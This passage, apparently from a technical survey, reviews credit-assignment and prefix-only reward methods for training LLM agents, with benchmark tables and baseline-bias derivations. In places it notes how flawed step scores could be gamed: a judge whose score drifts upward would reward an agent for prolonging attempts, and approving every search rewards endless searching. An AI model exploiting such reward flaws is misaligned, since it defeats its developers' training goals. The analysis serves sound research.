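| HCAPO | 7B | WebShop | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| SERL | 7B | ALFWorld | 75.3 | 90.0 |
| SERL | 7B | WebShop | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| StepOPSD | 1.7B | ALFWorld | 42.1 | 56.3 |
| StepOPSD | 3B | ALFWorld | 70.0 | 83.6 |

These are large gains, but Tan and colleagues took their GRPO results from earlier papers. In the same comparison, GiGPO reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop without any hindsight scoring, about the same as HCAPO. RELACE reports 96.4% and 79.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 9 and 11 points above HCAPO at that size, but it also takes the HCAPO figures from another paper. SERL also includes a small distillation loss, so the reweighting may not account for all of its improvement.

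The StepOPSD rows show the best of several settings. Another setting scored 69.5% with the larger model, slightly below GRPO, and the gains on question answering were only about 1 to 3 points. In both of the best settings, the formula can change an advantage by at most 1%. It is hard to see how such small changes could produce a gain of 14 points unless evening out the steps makes them much larger, and much of the gain may be due to luck in training.

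### Ten related methods under common conditions

*More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of comparison these papers lack. It compares GRPO with ten methods that add a better-informed teacher, using three sizes of Qwen3.5 on ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and a set of questions that require searching. The 132 training runs took more than 12,000 GPU-hours.

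GRPO averaged 49.7 across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Of the ten other methods, only PCSD (54.3) and AgentOPSD (51.3) averaged higher. The remaining eight averaged between 39.5 and 49.5, although each of the ten beat GRPO on at least one combination.

The study doesn't include HCAPO, TRACE, StepOPSD or SERL, so it neither confirms nor refutes their gains. It does include closely related methods. OCSD compares the probability of an action with and without the observations from the next two turns, and adjusts the advantage accordingly. RLSD uses nearly the same formula as SERL, but in this study its teacher received general advice about the task and no hindsight. The table shows their success rates on ALFWorld in percent.

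| Model | GRPO | OCSD | RLSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 28.5 | 42.3 | 46.6 |
| 4B | 82.1 | 52.3 | 84.4 |
| 9B | 62.7 | 86.2 | 89.2 |

On this benchmark alone, RLSD beat GRPO by almost 16 points on average, similar to the gains the other papers report. But the largest model trained with RLSD finished at 0% on WebShop, where GRPO reached 70%, and across all twelve combinations RLSD averaged 3.1 points below GRPO. OCSD beat GRPO in six of its twelve comparisons and lost the other six, and their averages were almost the same.

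Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Zhong and colleagues tested each trained model eight times but trained it only once, and GRPO did much worse on ALFWorld with the largest model than with the middle-sized one. Training was also unstable. With the middle-sized model, OCSD reached 85% on ALFWorld at step 60 but ended at 51%.

PCSD and AgentOPSD also took 17% and 19% longer to train than GRPO. When Zhong and colleagues limited every method to GRPO's training time, AgentOPSD's average on ALFWorld fell from 68.1% to 37.6%, below GRPO's 58.1%. The published gains of about 14 points may well be real in the settings where researchers measured them, but this study gives little reason to expect them elsewhere.

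### What a baseline can depend on

Tan and colleagues identify another weakness of GRPO, which a prefix-only rater is well suited to fix. GRPO compares an attempt's result with the average for the whole task, but after a good search has raised the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.7, the result should be compared with 0.7. HCAPO instead subtracts an average taken across many situations. Tan and colleagues argue that this average lies between the low values before a breakthrough and the high values after it, so the action that causes the breakthrough stands out. But by the same reasoning, a useless action after the breakthrough also looks better than average.

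The quantity that a training method subtracts from the reward is its *baseline*. With b for the baseline and R for the final reward, the average policy update is

E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | h_t) (R − b)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. If it depends only on the history h before the action, it doesn't change their average, because

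E[∇log π(a | h) b(h) | h] = b(h) Σ_a π(a | h) ∇log π(a | h) = b(h) ∇Σ_a π(a | h) = 0

The second equality uses π∇log π = ∇π. The last holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

Now let the baseline also read f, everything that followed the action. It no longer comes out of the sum, and the extra term becomes

Σ_a ∇π(a | h) E[b(h, f) | h, a]

This is zero if the baseline has the same average after every action. In general it doesn't, because different actions lead to different endings.

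In the flight example, the agent chooses the refundable fare 75% of the time after a good search and passes 90% of the time from there, compared with 10% after the $240 fare. The average update to the log-odds of the refundable fare is

0.75 × 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.15

Subtracting 0.7 from both rewards doesn't change the update. But if the rater has read the ending and outputs 0.9 after a pass and 0.1 after a fail, its scores average 0.82 after the refundable fare and 0.18 after the other. Subtracting these from the average rewards leaves 0.08 and −0.08. The update shrinks to 0.03, a fifth of its proper size, and a rater that identified every outcome perfectly would reduce it to zero. Shrinking every update equally would do little harm, but a rater that relies on the ending more at some steps than at others will distort the balance between those steps. If its averages for the two fares differed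 by more than 0.8, the update would push the agent toward the wrong fare.

GRPO itself breaks the rule slightly, because the group's average includes the attempt being compared with it. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, a group of eight attempts makes the average update one eighth smaller without changing its direction.

HCAPO instead multiplies the reward by a hindsight weight, which also changes the average update. In the theory behind HCAPO, the weighted reward is averaged over all the actions the policy might take from a given point and what follows them. HCAPO applies the weight only to the action the agent took, so the action's effect on success counts twice. Even with the exact ratio, the refundable fare would pass 90% of the time and each pass would count 1.29 times, for an average of 1.16 instead of 0.9. The $240 fare would average about 0.01 instead of 0.1. The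 refundable fare would still rank higher, but the gap between the two fares would be too large.

The derivation doesn't rule out all privileged information. A reference answer exists before the agent acts, and the agent can't see it, so the agent's choice of action is independent of the answer given the history. A baseline computed from the history and the answer therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as Baisero and Amato's result for critics would suggest. The forecasts in TRACE could serve as such a baseline, although Tao and colleagues use them as rewards.

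A prefix-only rater trained with hindsight labels can also serve as a baseline, however biased those labels are, because errors in a baseline affect the noise in the update but don't bias it. This holds only for the score from before the action. If training uses the score from after the action in place of the final result, the rater's errors do bias the update. The developer should also train the rater on other attempts, because if it has memorized how this attempt ended, its score depends on what happened later even though its input doesn't.

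### When there is no ending to read

A stronger argument for the prefix-only rater is that the direct methods can't help to choose an agent's next action or stop it before it pays, because there is no ending to read yet. (A later section covers how well stopping attempts early works.)

Some tasks also have no verifier, or one that takes too long. If the real test of a booking is whether the airline pays a refund three months later, a developer can't wait for it before every update. HCAPO, StepOPSD and SERL all require a final reward, and TRACE requires a reference answer as well. A rater trained on bookings with a known result could score new ones immediately, but those scores would be hard to check. If the attempt has finished and only the verdict is missing, a judge could read the whole attempt instead.

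The savings in computation are less clear. Scoring finished attempts with hindsight is already fast, because the model doesn't generate new text. It took about 8% of HCAPO's training time, and OCSD took almost exactly as long as GRPO overall. A student rater also has to score the steps, and someone has to train it first. The rater can save more time by ending attempts early, since generating them is usually the slowest part. If all attempts were equally long and a rater stopped half of them at the midpoint, generation would take about a quarter less time. But the stopped attempts would have no outcome, and counting them as failures would add the rater's mistakes to the training data.

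| Use | Is a prefix-only rater necessary? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the agent's next action | Yes |
| Stopping an attempt or asking a person for help | Yes |
| Giving credit before the outcome is available | Yes, unless a reference answer exists |
| Providing a baseline for policy updates | No, but the score can't depend on what followed the action |
| Reweighting the steps of a finished attempt | No |
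| Choosing among finished attempts | No |
| Finding the mistake in a failed attempt | No |

A developer can also use both kinds of rater in one system. For example, a prefix-only forecast could replace GRPO's group average as the baseline while a hindsight method adjusts the size of each update. The forecast would add no bias, but the hindsight weights could.

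## How accurate are raters that see only a prefix?

To choose an agent's next action, or to stop the agent before it buys the wrong ticket, a developer needs a score that is accurate while the attempt is still running. Researchers test such scores in three ways, and a rater can pass one test and fail another. They check whether the score predicts the final outcome, locates the step that went wrong, or correctly ranks alternative actions from the same point.

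### What each test measures

The usual measure for outcome prediction is AUROC, which measures how often a successful trajectory scores higher than a failed one. Suppose a rater scores four booking attempts halfway through. The two that later succeed score 0.9 and 0.4, and the two that later fail score 0.6 and 0.2. The success scores higher in three of the four pairs of one success and one failure, so the AUROC is 0.75.

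AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them wouldn't change it. Calibration measures whether the scores match actual pass rates. For instance, 80% of the attempts that a calibrated rater scores 0.8 go on to pass. Calibration isn't enough on its own either, since a rater that always outputs the overall pass rate is perfectly calibrated but gives every attempt the same score.

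A rater can be well calibrated and have a high AUROC even if its scores don't depend on the agent's steps. Suppose half the attempts are at an easy task, which the agent passes 90% of the time, and half are at a hard one, which it passes 10% of the time. A rater that always outputs the task's pass rate is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90, but it gives every step of an attempt the same score.

First-error accuracy is the share of attempts in which the rater and human annotators agree on the first wrong step. In the failed flight booking, annotators would mark the choice of the $240 fare. A rater that also marks the earlier search as wrong gets no credit for that attempt. An attempt without errors counts as correct if the rater marks no step as wrong, so a rater that never marks any step has an accuracy equal to the share of error-free attempts.

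Ranking actions taken from the same point is the most direct test of credit assignment. On the results page, a good rater should score the refundable fare above the $240 one. Both actions start from the same value, so the one with the higher chance of passing also has the higher advantage. Task difficulty and the agent's earlier steps are the same for both, so the rater can't use them to tell the actions apart.

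### Stopping runs whose outcome looks certain

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, predict outcomes to make benchmarks cheaper to run. They collected more than 21,000 attempts by coding, command-line and tool-using agents and labeled every prefix with the attempt's final result. They then trained two decision-tree ensembles, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The inputs are counts and timings (such as the number of edits and the steps since the last test), compressed text from the attempt and, on one benchmark, the overlap with a reference solution. A run stops as soon as either ensemble's calibrated probability reaches a threshold.

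To simulate a new agent, Shi and colleagues tested on one agent at a time and trained on the others. On TerminalBench, they also removed every training attempt that used the tested agent's model or, in a separate test, its harness. The table shows the results at their recommended thresholds.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Runs stopped as failures | Share that really failed | Runs stopped as successes | Share that really succeeded | Steps saved |
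|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 14.4% | 96.7% | 20.4% | 93.9% | 26.0% |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.90 | 19.3% | 89.4% | 1.6% | 82.7% | 25.4% |
| TerminalBench, new harness | 0.85 | 11.2% | 91.8% | 6.2% | 69.0% | 17.7% |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 27.6% | 96.6% | 0% | – | 23.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the system stopped 34.8% of runs and predicted the result correctly for 95.0% of those, so it recorded the wrong result for about 1.7% of all runs. The 95.0% accuracy excludes the other 65% of runs, in which neither classifier became confident enough to stop.

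Outside SWE-bench, the system could detect failure but rarely success. Its calibration was also worse with unfamiliar agents. On TerminalBench with a new harness, 77% of the runs it stopped as predicted successes at a threshold of 0.90 actually succeeded. At a threshold of 0.95, 66% did, though that figure covers only 0.6% of runs.

The classifiers could learn which tasks are hard because the other agents had attempted the same tasks, an advantage that a rater for new tasks wouldn't have. When Shi and colleagues removed all the counts and timings, the system still stopped 23.4% of runs on SWE-bench with 94.7% accuracy, using only text and the reference solution. Knowing which tasks are hard is useful to a team that reruns a fixed benchmark, but it isn't evidence that the classifiers can judge an agent's individual steps.

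### Ranking prefixes of equal length

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge unfinished attempts by coding agents. Its system, Contextual Early Reward (CER), combines the judge with a search.

1. The agent produces eight continuations of 20 steps each.
2. The system retrieves lessons from earlier tasks in which the judge had ranked attempts badly.
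3. A language model reads the lessons and the continuations and writes weighted criteria for this task and stage, such as whether the agent checked for new errors after an edit.
4. The judge scores every prefix on each criterion, citing evidence from the prefix, and the weighted average is the prefix's score.
5. The agent continues from the best prefixes, and the cycle repeats.

The evaluation on SWE-bench Verified measures how often the selected attempt solves the task.

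| Selection among eight | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Trained critic, first 20 steps | 57.8% | 64.2% |
| Trained critic, first 60 steps | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Judge with criteria, complete attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| CER, 20 steps | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| CER, up to 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice among complete attempts | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The 20-step row is the cleanest test of the scores, because the search starts to branch only after that point. The 60-step row includes the benefit of continuing from good prefixes, and many attempts had already ended by then. In a stricter comparison, Yao and colleagues kept only tasks in which all eight attempts were unfinished at step 20. CER solved 62.9% of these with Nemotron and 63.7% with Qwen, compared with 61.1% and 64.8% for the judge that read complete attempts. CER did about as well while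 reading far less, but it also had lessons from earlier tasks, which the other judge didn't.

The trained critic was hardly better than a random choice on these agents, which is a reason for caution about this whole line of work. It had been trained on the test results of other agents' attempts, using temporal-difference targets. Yao and colleagues suspect that such critics are sensitive to changes in the policy and the harness, which would fit the results for new harnesses on TerminalBench.

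There is also a limit to how early success can be predicted. In 500 attempts by a smaller agent, the median first edit came at step 22 and the median first test of an edit at step 28. Before that, the agent had mostly opened files. Yao and colleagues predicted success from the share of files in the correct fix that the agent had touched. The AUROC peaked at only 0.608, at step 25, because agents often find the right files but write the wrong fix.

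In a separate experiment, CER's scores after 40 steps served as rewards for training a policy. Yao and colleagues compared the scores of prefixes from successful and failed attempts at the same task. The successful attempt had the higher score in 60.9% of about 22,000 pairs.

That seems low, but even a perfect rater wouldn't reach 100%, because a better prefix can still lead to a failure. Suppose that one prefix has a 0.7 chance of passing and another has 0.6. When exactly one of them passes, it is the better one with probability

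(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.609

A perfect rater would therefore also get 60.9% if all the pairs were this close, but 60.9% would be a poor result if they were typically further apart. Interpreting the figure requires knowing the true chances.

Yao and colleagues decline to measure accuracy prefix by prefix for a similar reason, since each prefix has only one recorded ending. They are right that one ending can't show whether the score for a single prefix is accurate. Over many prefixes, however, the chance variation in endings averages out, so AUROC and calibration work without knowing any prefix's true value.

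### A score that rises whatever happens

CER compares prefixes at the same step, while a process reward model has to compare different steps of one attempt. Yao and colleagues tested whether CER could do this too. They scored one Nemotron attempt at each of the 500 tasks every 10 steps, without comparing it to other attempts, and treated the score as a forecast of success. They gave the judge the same lessons at every step to keep conditions constant.

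The mean score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100 although the outcomes were fixed, so the scores can't have been calibrated at both steps. Calibrated forecasts for individual attempts may rise or fall, but at every step their average over a fixed set of attempts must equal the share that pass.

The forecasts also became much worse, with cross-entropy (the loss from the section on training objectives) rising from 0.755 to 3.514. Forecasting 0.5 for every attempt would give 0.693, so the scores were already worse than that at step 10. A loss of 3.5 requires many scores extremely close to 1 for attempts that failed, or to 0 for attempts that passed.

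A simple model shows how a score like this can still rank prefixes of equal length. Let V be the true chance of success and suppose that the judge adds an offset b that depends only on the step number:

s_t = V(h_t) + b_t

For two prefixes at the same step, the offset cancels, and the difference in scores is exactly the difference in value. Within one attempt, it doesn't cancel:

s_{t+10} − s_t = [V(h_{t+10}) − V(h_t)] + [b_{t+10} − b_t]

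The mean score rose by about 0.047 per 10 steps. If a small mistake lowered the agent's chance of passing from 0.70 to 0.67 over 10 steps, the score would still rise by 0.017. Ten steps of rereading the same files would raise it by the full 0.047. If these changes were used as rewards, the agent would gain by taking longer.

Subtracting the average score of other attempts at the same step would remove this drift if it were the same for all attempts. But it may differ between attempts, since a judge could score a busy attempt higher than a quiet one. Yao and colleagues mention grouping or calibration at each step as a remedy, but point out that this would require a group of samples at every step. They conclude that CER in its current form isn't suitable as a general process reward model.

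The test doesn't show whether the ranking of attempts also got worse, because poor calibration alone can raise cross-entropy and AUROC isn't reported at each step. Scoring prefixes one at a time also removes the side-by-side comparison that CER relies on. Raters trained on outcomes at every step, like the classifiers in EarlyEval, should be less likely to drift, because their training penalizes an average score that moves away from the pass rate.

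### How sure is the rater?

Two prefixes can both score 0.75 when the rater has good grounds for one score and is nearly guessing at the other. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a prefix-only rater called BetaPRM to tell these cases apart. It outputs a chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the rater is surer of μ. Together they define a Beta distribution over the possible chances of success, with standard deviation

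σ = √[μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)]

For μ = 0.75, a concentration of 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.25, and a concentration of 30 gives 0.08.

The training data are mathematical and visual reasoning problems with N = 16 continuations from each prefix, of which K reach the right answer. A standard rater learns to output K/N. BetaPRM instead learns to make the observed count likely:

P(K | N) = C(N, K) × B(K + μκ, N − K + (1 − μ)κ) / B(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

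where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N and B is the Beta function. If a rater is sure of 0.75 and only 4 of 16 continuations succeed, its loss is large. A rater that gave 0.75 with a low concentration loses less. A further penalty discourages high concentration when μ is far from K/N.

The uncertainty here is about the chance of success, not the outcome. A rater with μ = 0.5 and a very high concentration is sure that the attempt has a 50% chance of success.

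Li and colleagues used the rater to choose among 16 solutions on four benchmarks. It beat a standard process reward model by an average of 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. These gains reflect the combined effect of the new loss and a selection rule that marks down solutions with many uncertain steps. Sampling more solutions only when the scores were uncertain used up to a third fewer tokens than always sampling 16.

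None of these problems involves an agent, and the method would be hard to transfer to agents because most agent prefixes have only one ending. With N = 1, the formula above gives success a probability of μ and failure a probability of 1 − μ, whatever κ is. The loss then reduces to ordinary cross-entropy and provides no information about reliability. Learning κ this way requires several continuations from the same prefix, which many agent environments don't allow.

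### Finding the faulty step

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected human judgements of individual agent steps. The benchmark has 1,000 attempts by five models at 200 tasks, which include searching for information, calling tools and dealing with customers. Annotators gave each of the 8,509 steps one of three labels:

- +1 if the step is correct and advances the task,
- 0 if it is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as opening a valid link that returns an error,
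- −1 if it is wrong or harmful.

Two experts labeled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.767, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts could consult official solutions and the labels of three language models, which may have made them agree more often. When a separate group relabeled 100 attempts without the models' labels, it agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps, which is still high for judgements of this kind.

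After the agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the flight example, paying would get the same −1 as choosing the wrong fare, although the choice lowered the chance of passing by 0.6 and the payment by only 0.1. The labels can therefore show where an attempt first went wrong, but not how much each step lowered the chance of passing.

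A correct forecast of an attempt's outcome is weak evidence of whether its individual steps are correct. In failed attempts at the tool-calling tasks from BFCL, 64.3% of the steps were correct. In successful attempts at the HotpotQA search tasks, 14.0% of the steps were wrong.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges. Each judge read the complete attempt and labeled all the steps in one answer. Its instructions were to avoid hindsight bias and use only the information available at each step, but it could see the later steps, so these results don't measure prefix-only accuracy. The table shows selected results, in percent.

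| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

A little over 60% of all steps appear to be labeled +1, based on the label shares and attempt lengths that Fan and colleagues report. A judge that approved every step would therefore have about that step accuracy, and eight of the eleven open models scored 60% or less. Newer models may well do better.

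The best proprietary judge and the best open one both leaned towards positive labels, the open one more strongly. Both had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labeled +1. According to Fan and colleagues, this happens because it often becomes clear only later whether an exploratory step was useful, for instance when the agent does or doesn't use what it found. A rater that sees only the prefix doesn't have that information. If it approves of every search that looks reasonable, training on its scores rewards an agent for continuing to search.

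Long attempts were harder to judge. On the longest quarter of attempts in each dataset, step accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower and first-error accuracy 11 to 22 points lower. Models that labeled steps well also tended to judge the final outcome well (correlation 0.81), but some Llama and Qwen models with similar outcome accuracy differed clearly in step accuracy.

### What a judge adds to the result and the cost

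After an attempt, a developer usually knows whether it passed the visible check and how much it cost. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured what a judge's score adds to this. Their agents, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, wrote tests for known bugs in Python projects without seeing the fixes. The visible check was whether a test ran and failed on the buggy code, as it should.

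Neither the agent nor the judge saw the result that determined whether a test was useful. Besides looking right on the buggy code, a useful test has to pass once the real fix is in place, pass again when repeated, and keep failing after an unrelated change. Only 208 of the 1,255 attempts met all these conditions. Among the tests that looked right on the buggy code, 28.8% did.

The judges rated the quality of each attempt on five scales without seeing the verdict of the visible check. They read the whole attempt, including the submitted test, so this isn't a prefix-only evaluation either. The visible result and the cost together predicted the hidden result with an AUROC of 0.826.

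| Judge | AUROC of the score alone | Gain over result and cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.642 | +0.014 | −0.011 to +0.050 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.676 | +0.020 | −0.014 to +0.060 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.665 | +0.023 | −0.006 to +0.065 |
| Qwen3 14B, with reasoning | 0.700 | +0.018 | −0.012 to +0.057 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.728 | +0.050 | +0.013 to +0.095 |

The four smaller judges showed no gain distinguishable from zero, though the intervals do not rule out modest gains. The largest judge did show a gain, and it beat each of the others in direct comparisons on the same attempts. A second family of models showed the same pattern, with a gain of 0.049 for Gemma 3 27B and almost none for the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions. Yan and colleagues do not claim that size itself is the cause.

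The paper claims that eight simple counts, such as the number of searches and test runs, can replace most of what the large judge adds, but its figures don't really support this. Adding the counts raised the baseline's AUROC only from 0.826 to 0.827. The judge's gain over the baseline fell from 0.050 to 0.020 mainly because the counts lowered the AUROC of the model that already had the judge's score from 0.876 to 0.847. The more likely explanation is that the counts don't carry over well from one project to another.

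Giving the judge the visible verdict raised the AUROC of its score from 0.728 to 0.831. Giving it the correct fix instead made no clear difference. Much of the apparent accuracy of a judge that sees the outcome may therefore come from repeating a result the developer already has.

The average gain also varied widely by agent. It was 0.110 on attempts by the weakest agent and at most 0.020 on those by the other two. Two of the seven projects supplied 91% of the useful tests. Yan and colleagues report only one result for prefixes. A score based on the first four of up to 14 actions added 0.061 over a baseline for the same prefix, but they give no interval for it.

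### Comparing actions from the same point

Most of these results compare attempts at different tasks, and a good rater's advantage can shrink when the attempts are at the same task. Yan and colleagues found 46 pairs of attempts in which the same agent tried the same task and got the same visible result but different hidden results. The judge ranked 26 pairs correctly and 9 incorrectly, and tied on 11. But using its score to choose among several attempts at a task improved the result by only 0.006.

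CER's search comes closer to comparing actions, because after the first round it compares continuations that share a prefix. Comparing them evidently matters, since success on a sample of 100 tasks fell by 3 to 4 percentage points when the judge scored each continuation separately. But the continuations are 20 steps long, so the results don't show whether the judge can rank single actions.

A direct test would save the booking site at the results page, try each fare many times from there, and compare the pass rates with the rater's scores. If two actions have true pass rates of 0.7 and 0.6, each needs about 180 runs for the difference to reach two standard errors. A benchmark could use far fewer runs per pair and average over many pairs, as long as it compared raters with the best achievable agreement rather than 100%.

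The earlier experiments with smaller units gave mixed results. Gao and colleagues' rater, trained only on final outcomes, failed to identify the tokens that mattered, but Jia and colleagues' memory critic, trained partly on deletion tests, picked out the important entries.

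## Do the scores make agents better?

Developers use step scores to make agents succeed more often or cost less to train. Success rates are easy to measure, but a higher success rate doesn't show that the right steps received high scores.

In the failed flight booking, accurate step scores would be +0.2 for the search, −0.6 for the choice of fare and −0.1 for the payment. Suppose a developer adds such scores to the outcome reward, and the trained agent passes 60% of the time instead of 50%. The penalty on the fare choice may have caused the improvement, but so may the lower total reward for the failed attempt, since the scores add up to −0.5. The improvement may also be due to chance variation between the two training runs.

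Shuffling the scores within each attempt can separate these explanations. A shuffle keeps the total at −0.5 but puts the −0.6 on the choice of fare only one time in three. If shuffled scores help just as much, credit for individual steps can't be the reason they help. Giving every step the average score of −0.17 is a similar test with less noise. When Jia and colleagues shuffled the results of their deletion tests for memory agents, those results no longer gave any benefit.

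The right comparison depends on how the developer uses the scores. Where the scores affect training, every comparison also needs several training runs.

| Use of the scores | What else could explain the result | Comparison that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidates | More sampling | A random choice, or a choice among finished attempts, with the same computation |
| Stopping attempts early | Shorter training might cost just as little | Ordinary training with the same computation, or stopping attempts at random |
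| Adding to the outcome reward | A bonus for certain habits or for good attempts as a whole | Outcome reward alone, and shuffled or constant step scores |
| Replacing the outcome reward | The policy might end up in the same place with any reward | The verifier's reward, and a random reward |

### Choosing among candidates

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, compared three kinds of rater, all built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on nine agent tasks. The explicit rater learned values from a tree search, which ran many continuations from each situation and averaged their final rewards. The implicit rater learned from the final rewards of whole attempts, as in Yuan and colleagues' method. The third was a prompted judge with no additional training. The first two raters were trained only on data from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

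An untrained policy, also Llama 3 8B, made five attempts at each task, and the rater picked one. The table compares the chosen attempt with a single greedy attempt, in which the policy always takes its most likely token. Scores are out of 100 and mostly measure how much of the task the agent completed. PDDL is a set of planning games.

| Method | All nine tasks | WebShop | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | PDDL |
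|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy attempt | 52.7 | 57.8 | 48.5 | 52.1 | 37.7 |
| Best of 5, prompted judge | 52.1 | 55.6 | 29.3 | 58.3 | 22.9 |
| Best of 5, implicit rater | 54.7 | 60.5 | 35.4 | 58.2 | 26.0 |
| Best of 5, explicit rater | 61.5 | 62.4 | 50.1 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Beam search, explicit rater | 63.3 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 71.2 | 41.4 |

The explicit rater guided the search best, beating a greedy attempt by 8.8 points. The search used five times as much sampling, but the judge also had five attempts to choose from and gained nothing overall, so more attempts alone probably don't explain the improvement. The explicit and implicit raters learned from different amounts of data, which could have favored the explicit one. But with only about 4,000 training situations, the explicit rater still reached 57.6, above the implicit rater's 54.7.

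Choosing among five finished attempts doesn't test whether the rater credits individual steps correctly. The beam search does use step scores, and the rater can score each proposed action before the environment responds because its input leaves out the latest response. (Including that response raised the best-of-5 average only from 61.5 to 62.0.) But the search considered 25 candidate actions at each step, compared with five across the separate attempts. It gained 1.8 points and did worse on four of the nine tasks. Choosing the best of 25 finished attempts might have gained as much. Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM is stronger evidence that crediting individual steps helps, because it beat copied outcomes on WebShop with the same search.

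The explicit rater also helped policies that hadn't supplied its training data. With Llama 3 70B, the average score rose from 62.4 to 74.9, a larger gain than with the 8B model. With Qwen2.5 14B, the average rose by 7.2 points, but the score on one set of tool tasks fell from 80.0 to 48.3, so a developer would have to test the rater on each new combination of policy and task.

### Stopping attempts early

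Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, used a forecaster called Precog-RM to make training cheaper by stopping attempts once their outcome looked clear. A fixed text encoder turns each action and response into a vector, and a small transformer combines these into one vector for the attempt so far. For each task, the system also averages the vectors of earlier attempts that passed, and does the same for those that failed. The forecast depends on the new attempt's distance from each average:

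p(pass) = e^(−d_pass) / (e^(−d_pass) + e^(−d_fail))

When the distances are 1 and 3, the predicted chance of passing is 0.88. The forecaster uses only a prefix of the current attempt, but it also needs finished attempts at the same task for comparison.

On new τ²-bench tasks, stopping attempts when the forecast's confidence reached 0.9 ended 45% of them early and saved 20% of the steps. The forecast was right for 84% of the stopped attempts, whereas a calibrated forecast would have been right for at least 90%. With a threshold of 0.8, the forecast was right for 74% of the stopped attempts. On AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical consultations, the forecasts were close to chance.

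Gill and colleagues then used the forecaster while training Qwen3 8B with GRPO on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. When a forecast crossed the threshold in either direction, the system stopped the attempt and used the predicted result as its reward. Each group had 16 attempts, and in some settings four of them always ran to the end. The table shows averages over three training runs. Before training, the model's success rate was 20.8%.

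| Threshold | Attempts that always finish | Source of the comparison attempts | Computation saved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 16 | – | – | 35.0% |
| 0.80 | 4 | Current run | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| 0.70 | 4 | Current run | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| 0.70 | 0 | Current run | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| 0.65 | 0 | Current run | 43.0% | 30.8% |
| 0.80 | 0 | Collected in advance | 47.3% | 31.9% |
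| 0.70 | 0 | Collected in advance | 63.0% | 28.3% |

Gill and colleagues describe the setting that saved 47.3% as comparable to ordinary training because its success rate was within one standard deviation of the baseline. With three runs, that is a weak standard. The 3.1-point difference has a standard error of about 3.0, so the results are compatible with no loss and with a loss of 6 points. Some loss seems likely, since five of the six settings finished below the baseline and the one that saved the most finished lowest. The setting that saved 47.3% kept 78% of the improvement from training.

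To judge this trade, we need to know what ordinary training achieves with the same computation, but the table compares runs of 50 batches each. If an ordinary run of about half that length also reached 32%, the forecasts would have contributed nothing. Stopping the same number of attempts at random points would help show how much the forecasts matter, although the developer would need another way to reward the stopped attempts.

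Random errors in the forecasts do less harm than systematic ones. If 16% of successes are scored as failures and 16% of failures as successes, the average reward is 0.84 for a success and 0.16 for a failure, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.68 but still favors success. Systematic errors, such as predicting failure too often for careful attempts, would train the policy to be less careful. In either case, the forecast only replaces the final reward, so the experiment tests forecasts of outcomes, not credit for individual steps.

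### Adding step scores to the outcome reward

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5 9B to edit movie trailers. In three of the four types of task, the agent selects shots, puts them in order or decides where to cut them. Before training, it took 15 to 22 turns on average for these tasks and 87 for the fourth type, Fine Cut, which involves sound and transitions.

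For credit at the level of turns, a judge model scores each turn from the history and the tool's response, without seeing later turns. The system compares the score with those of other attempts at the same task and the same turn number, then adds the result to the GRPO advantage:

A_t = A_outcome + λA_process

In one version, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, so only the outcome counted from then on. To assign credit to individual tokens, the model learned to match a copy of itself that was also given either the reference answer or another model's suggestions for each turn. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how many attempts ran out of budget.

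| Training | Fine Cut | Average of the other three | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.39 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores, fixed weight | 0.24 | 0.41 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.29 | 0.57 | 6.2% |
| Token targets, reference answers | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.5% |
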